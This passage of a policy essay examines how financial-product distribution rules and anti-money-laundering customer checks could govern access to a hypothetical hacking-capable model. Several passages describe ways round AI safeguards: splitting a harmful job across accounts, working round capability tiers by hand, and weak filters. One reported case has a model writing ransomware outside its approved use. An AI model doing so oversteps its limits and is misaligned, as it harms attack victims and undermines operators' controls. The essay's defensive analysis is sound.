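If a defender's access is worth A$10,000 and an attacker does A$10 million of harm, L is 1,000 times B, and the developer should use the strict check with no second review. L counts only the harm that access to Model H adds, so if the attacker could do most of that harm with an open-weight model, L might be A$500,000, or 50 times B. The looser check with a second review would then be the better choice. Neither amount is known precisely, but a developer that publishes its estimates lets others challenge them.

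### Anti-money-laundering checks and dishonest customers

The DDO were written for customers who misjudge a product, but an attacker will lie. Banks already have rules for customers who lie. They must know each client's identity and money-laundering risk, and monitor and report suspicious behaviour. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) adds that they must identify the beneficial owner (the person who really controls the client) and keep out anyone on a blacklist.

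For several years, people have proposed adapting these checks to AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended them for companies that rent out the computing power needed to train models. Model H needs a different version, which BlueDot, a provider of AI safety courses, distinguishes from that proposal: AI companies check their own users.

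| | DDO | Anti-money-laundering rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Protect the customer | Protect the public from the customer |
| Expected problem | The customer misjudges the product | The customer hides the purpose |
| What the firm assesses | A class of customers | Each customer and whoever controls it |
| What the firm monitors | How customers fare | What customers do |
| Response to a warning | Review the product and how it is sold | Report the customer's activity |

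The anti-money-laundering approach is the better model for admitting and monitoring users, and the evidence required for Attack access follows it. But its duties mainly concern individual customers. A bank that reports a hundred suspicious clients doesn't have to publish whom an account is for, or stop offering the account while it finds out what went wrong. The design and distribution obligations (DDO) add both of these duties.

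Banks' checks also miss a lot of money laundering. United Nations officials estimate that laundering amounts to 2.1 to 4 per cent of the world economy, although nobody knows how much higher it would be without the checks. An attacker could copy the launderers' method by splitting a job into harmless-looking requests across several accounts. The developer has a better chance of noticing this if it knows that the same person controls all the accounts.

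Identity checks cannot enforce a limit on use. In April 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, refused a security researcher's request to look for patterns in some new configuration options. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes applying to the verification programme and being approved a few days later. The approval excluded writing ransomware, but the model wrote some anyway. This is one person's experience, from six months before Anthropic introduced its current tiers. Still, Model H's developer would need to block the excluded uses technically as well as list them.

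*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) combines both kinds of control for AI tools in biology. Research institutions vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them, software screens what the tools produce, and users are monitored for behaviour that doesn't match their declared research. In security, an employer or professional body could vouch for users. Independent researchers would benefit only if some organisation were willing to vouch for them.

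### A general-purpose model has many target markets

The same model may write poems, fix a shop's website and break into a bank, so no single class of users suits everything it can do. Financial regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. When customers can choose options that change a product's key features, ASIC lets the issuer describe several sub-markets in one TMD. A retirement fund, for example, can describe a sub-market for each investment option or group of options. Model H's levels of access are sub-markets of this kind, defined by capability.

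ASIC expects a separate sub-market only for choices that change whom the product is appropriate for, and it wants issuers to identify those choices using data on outcomes. A developer following this approach would write separate entries for exploits and perhaps for dangerous biology, and include poems and websites in the general entry.

But capabilities are harder to separate than investment options. Someone with Repair access could paste in code that hospitals use, find a flaw, and write the exploit by hand. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict everyone's access to one of the most useful defensive functions. The draft allows this risk because writing the exploit still takes skill.

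The filters that keep capabilities apart also vary in quality. When screening requests, the filter in *Iris Content Guard* beat every rival in 11 of 14 categories of harm, but it caught only 61.1 per cent of requests about chemical weapons and did worse there than the best rival. A developer therefore has to test each boundary separately, as the trigger for Repair access requires.

### Harm that a review cannot undo

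The DDO allows up to 10 business days, or two weeks, for a review, which is about as long as the researcher in the Reuters story watched the hacker at work. A developer that took the full period could finish its review after the damage was done. Under the draft, the developer instead suspends the user first and reviews the determination afterwards.

If five attackers are among the approved users, the developer may have to stop admissions several times a year, delaying honest applicants by up to a week each time. Existing users keep their access, so a security team handling an emergency would not lose its tools because another user committed a crime.

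Starting with a small group limits the damage but is a weak test of the developer's vetting. Suppose five attackers are among the approved users, and the developer admits 5 per cent of the approved users to a three-month trial. The chance that none of the attackers is in the trial group is 77 per cent (0.95⁵). The trial would then probably go well, and the developer could easily conclude that its vetting works.

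The developer could test the check more directly by hiring people to apply with invented work histories and counting how many are approved. If reviewers approve 12 of 100 such applications, the check stops roughly 88 per cent of that kind of deception. The rate for professional criminals could be lower, since they may lie better than hired testers. But the developer would have a measured value for d before any real attacker caused harm, which no review trigger can provide.

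### The developer's interest in a broad definition

If each of the 500 defenders whom the check wrongly refuses would have paid US$200 a month, the developer loses US$1.2 million a year. It can recover that revenue by relaxing the check, and most of the harm from any extra attackers falls on other people, so a developer that writes its own definition has a clear reason to make it broad.

The EU's product governance rules address a similar conflict by requiring manufacturers to manage conflicts of interest, including in how they pay staff, and distributors to ensure that clients' interests don't suffer from "commercial or funding pressures". For Model H, this would mean that the people who approve applications don't report to the sales department or earn more for approving more. The outside auditor also helps guard against this conflict, as long as the developer cannot dismiss the auditor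 for an unwelcome result.

Fear of blame can also make a developer too strict. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* warns that a fully closed model can narrow the benefit to defenders and make it depend on the vendor's private decisions. The auditor therefore examines refusals as well as approvals.

### Whether a regulator could judge it

A financial regulator would struggle to judge whether an exploit test is any good, and governments have trouble hiring people who can. But an inspector without that expertise could still spot many faults, such as the worst of Binance's approvals. The inspector can check whether a developer phoned the referees, whether staff met the four-hour limit, and whether sales managers overruled reviewers.

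Specialists can do the technical part. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends piloting its stricter levels of outside assessment, starting with the companies closest to the state of the art. The pilots would use procedural methods available today, such as intensive vetting of the auditors, and test technical ones, such as detecting changes to models a company uses internally. The report predicts that the procedural methods will not fully scale. There is also a risk that the few people with the right skills depend on the developers for most of their work.

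A regulator can see reports from all developers, which no single developer can. This matters because a user removed by one company for misuse may apply to another the next day. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) calls for reporting regimes for AI-enabled attacks, secure channels for sharing what attackers do, and legal protection for developers that disclose this information, so that defenders don't have to rely on one firm's voluntary disclosure. Such a system would need a way to correct mistakes, because a wrongly reported researcher could lose access everywhere at once.

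### Which parts of the DDO transfer

| Part of the DDO | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A written, public determination (s 994B) | With changes | Users need to see the criteria, but alarm settings should stay confidential |
| Fit: the product suits the target market (s 994B) | Not at all | A hacking model can suit a criminal perfectly |
| Reach: customers are likely to be in the target market (s 994B) | With changes | Almost all applicants are honest, so the limit has to be on expected harm |
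| Distribution conditions (s 994B) | As they are | A developer can limit what resellers pass on and to whom |
| Reasonable steps (s 994E) | As they are | The duty already grows with the likelihood and degree of harm |
| Exemptions for wholesale clients and personal advice | Not at all | Expertise makes a hostile user more dangerous, and a vendor may not have vetted its client |
| Records, and the regulator's power to demand them (ss 994F, 994H) | As they are | An inspector needs the reasons for each decision |
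| Distributors' reports (s 994F) | With changes | The victims are not customers, so resellers should report suspicious use instead of complaints |
| Notice of significant dealings (s 994G) | With changes | One hostile user is significant, and 10 business days is too long |
| Review triggers and deadlines (s 994C) | With changes | The developer has to suspend access before it reviews anything |
| Stop orders (s 994J) | With changes | An order must reach existing users as well as new ones, and cannot recall a downloaded model |
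| Compensation for clients (s 994M) | With changes | The people who suffer the loss are strangers to the developer |

A duty to take reasonable steps can suit even a dangerous model, although a firm could comply and still admit someone outside the target market. A check that stops 99 per cent of hostile applicants still has a 39 per cent chance of letting in at least one of 50. If the law punished every such admission, however careful the developer had been, many developers would probably stop offering the capability to defenders. The duty also grows with the possible harm, so a court could expect far more of Model H's developer than of a CFD firm.

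Compensation would need the most redrafting. The Parliament of Australia gave the right to sue to "the client", so a hospital attacked by an approved user would have a weak claim. Even with a broader right, the hospital would have to show that the attacker used Model H and that proper vetting would have kept the attacker out. The developer holds most of the evidence on both points, so the right would be of little use unless the developer had kept its records for longer than 60 days and a court could order it to hand them over.
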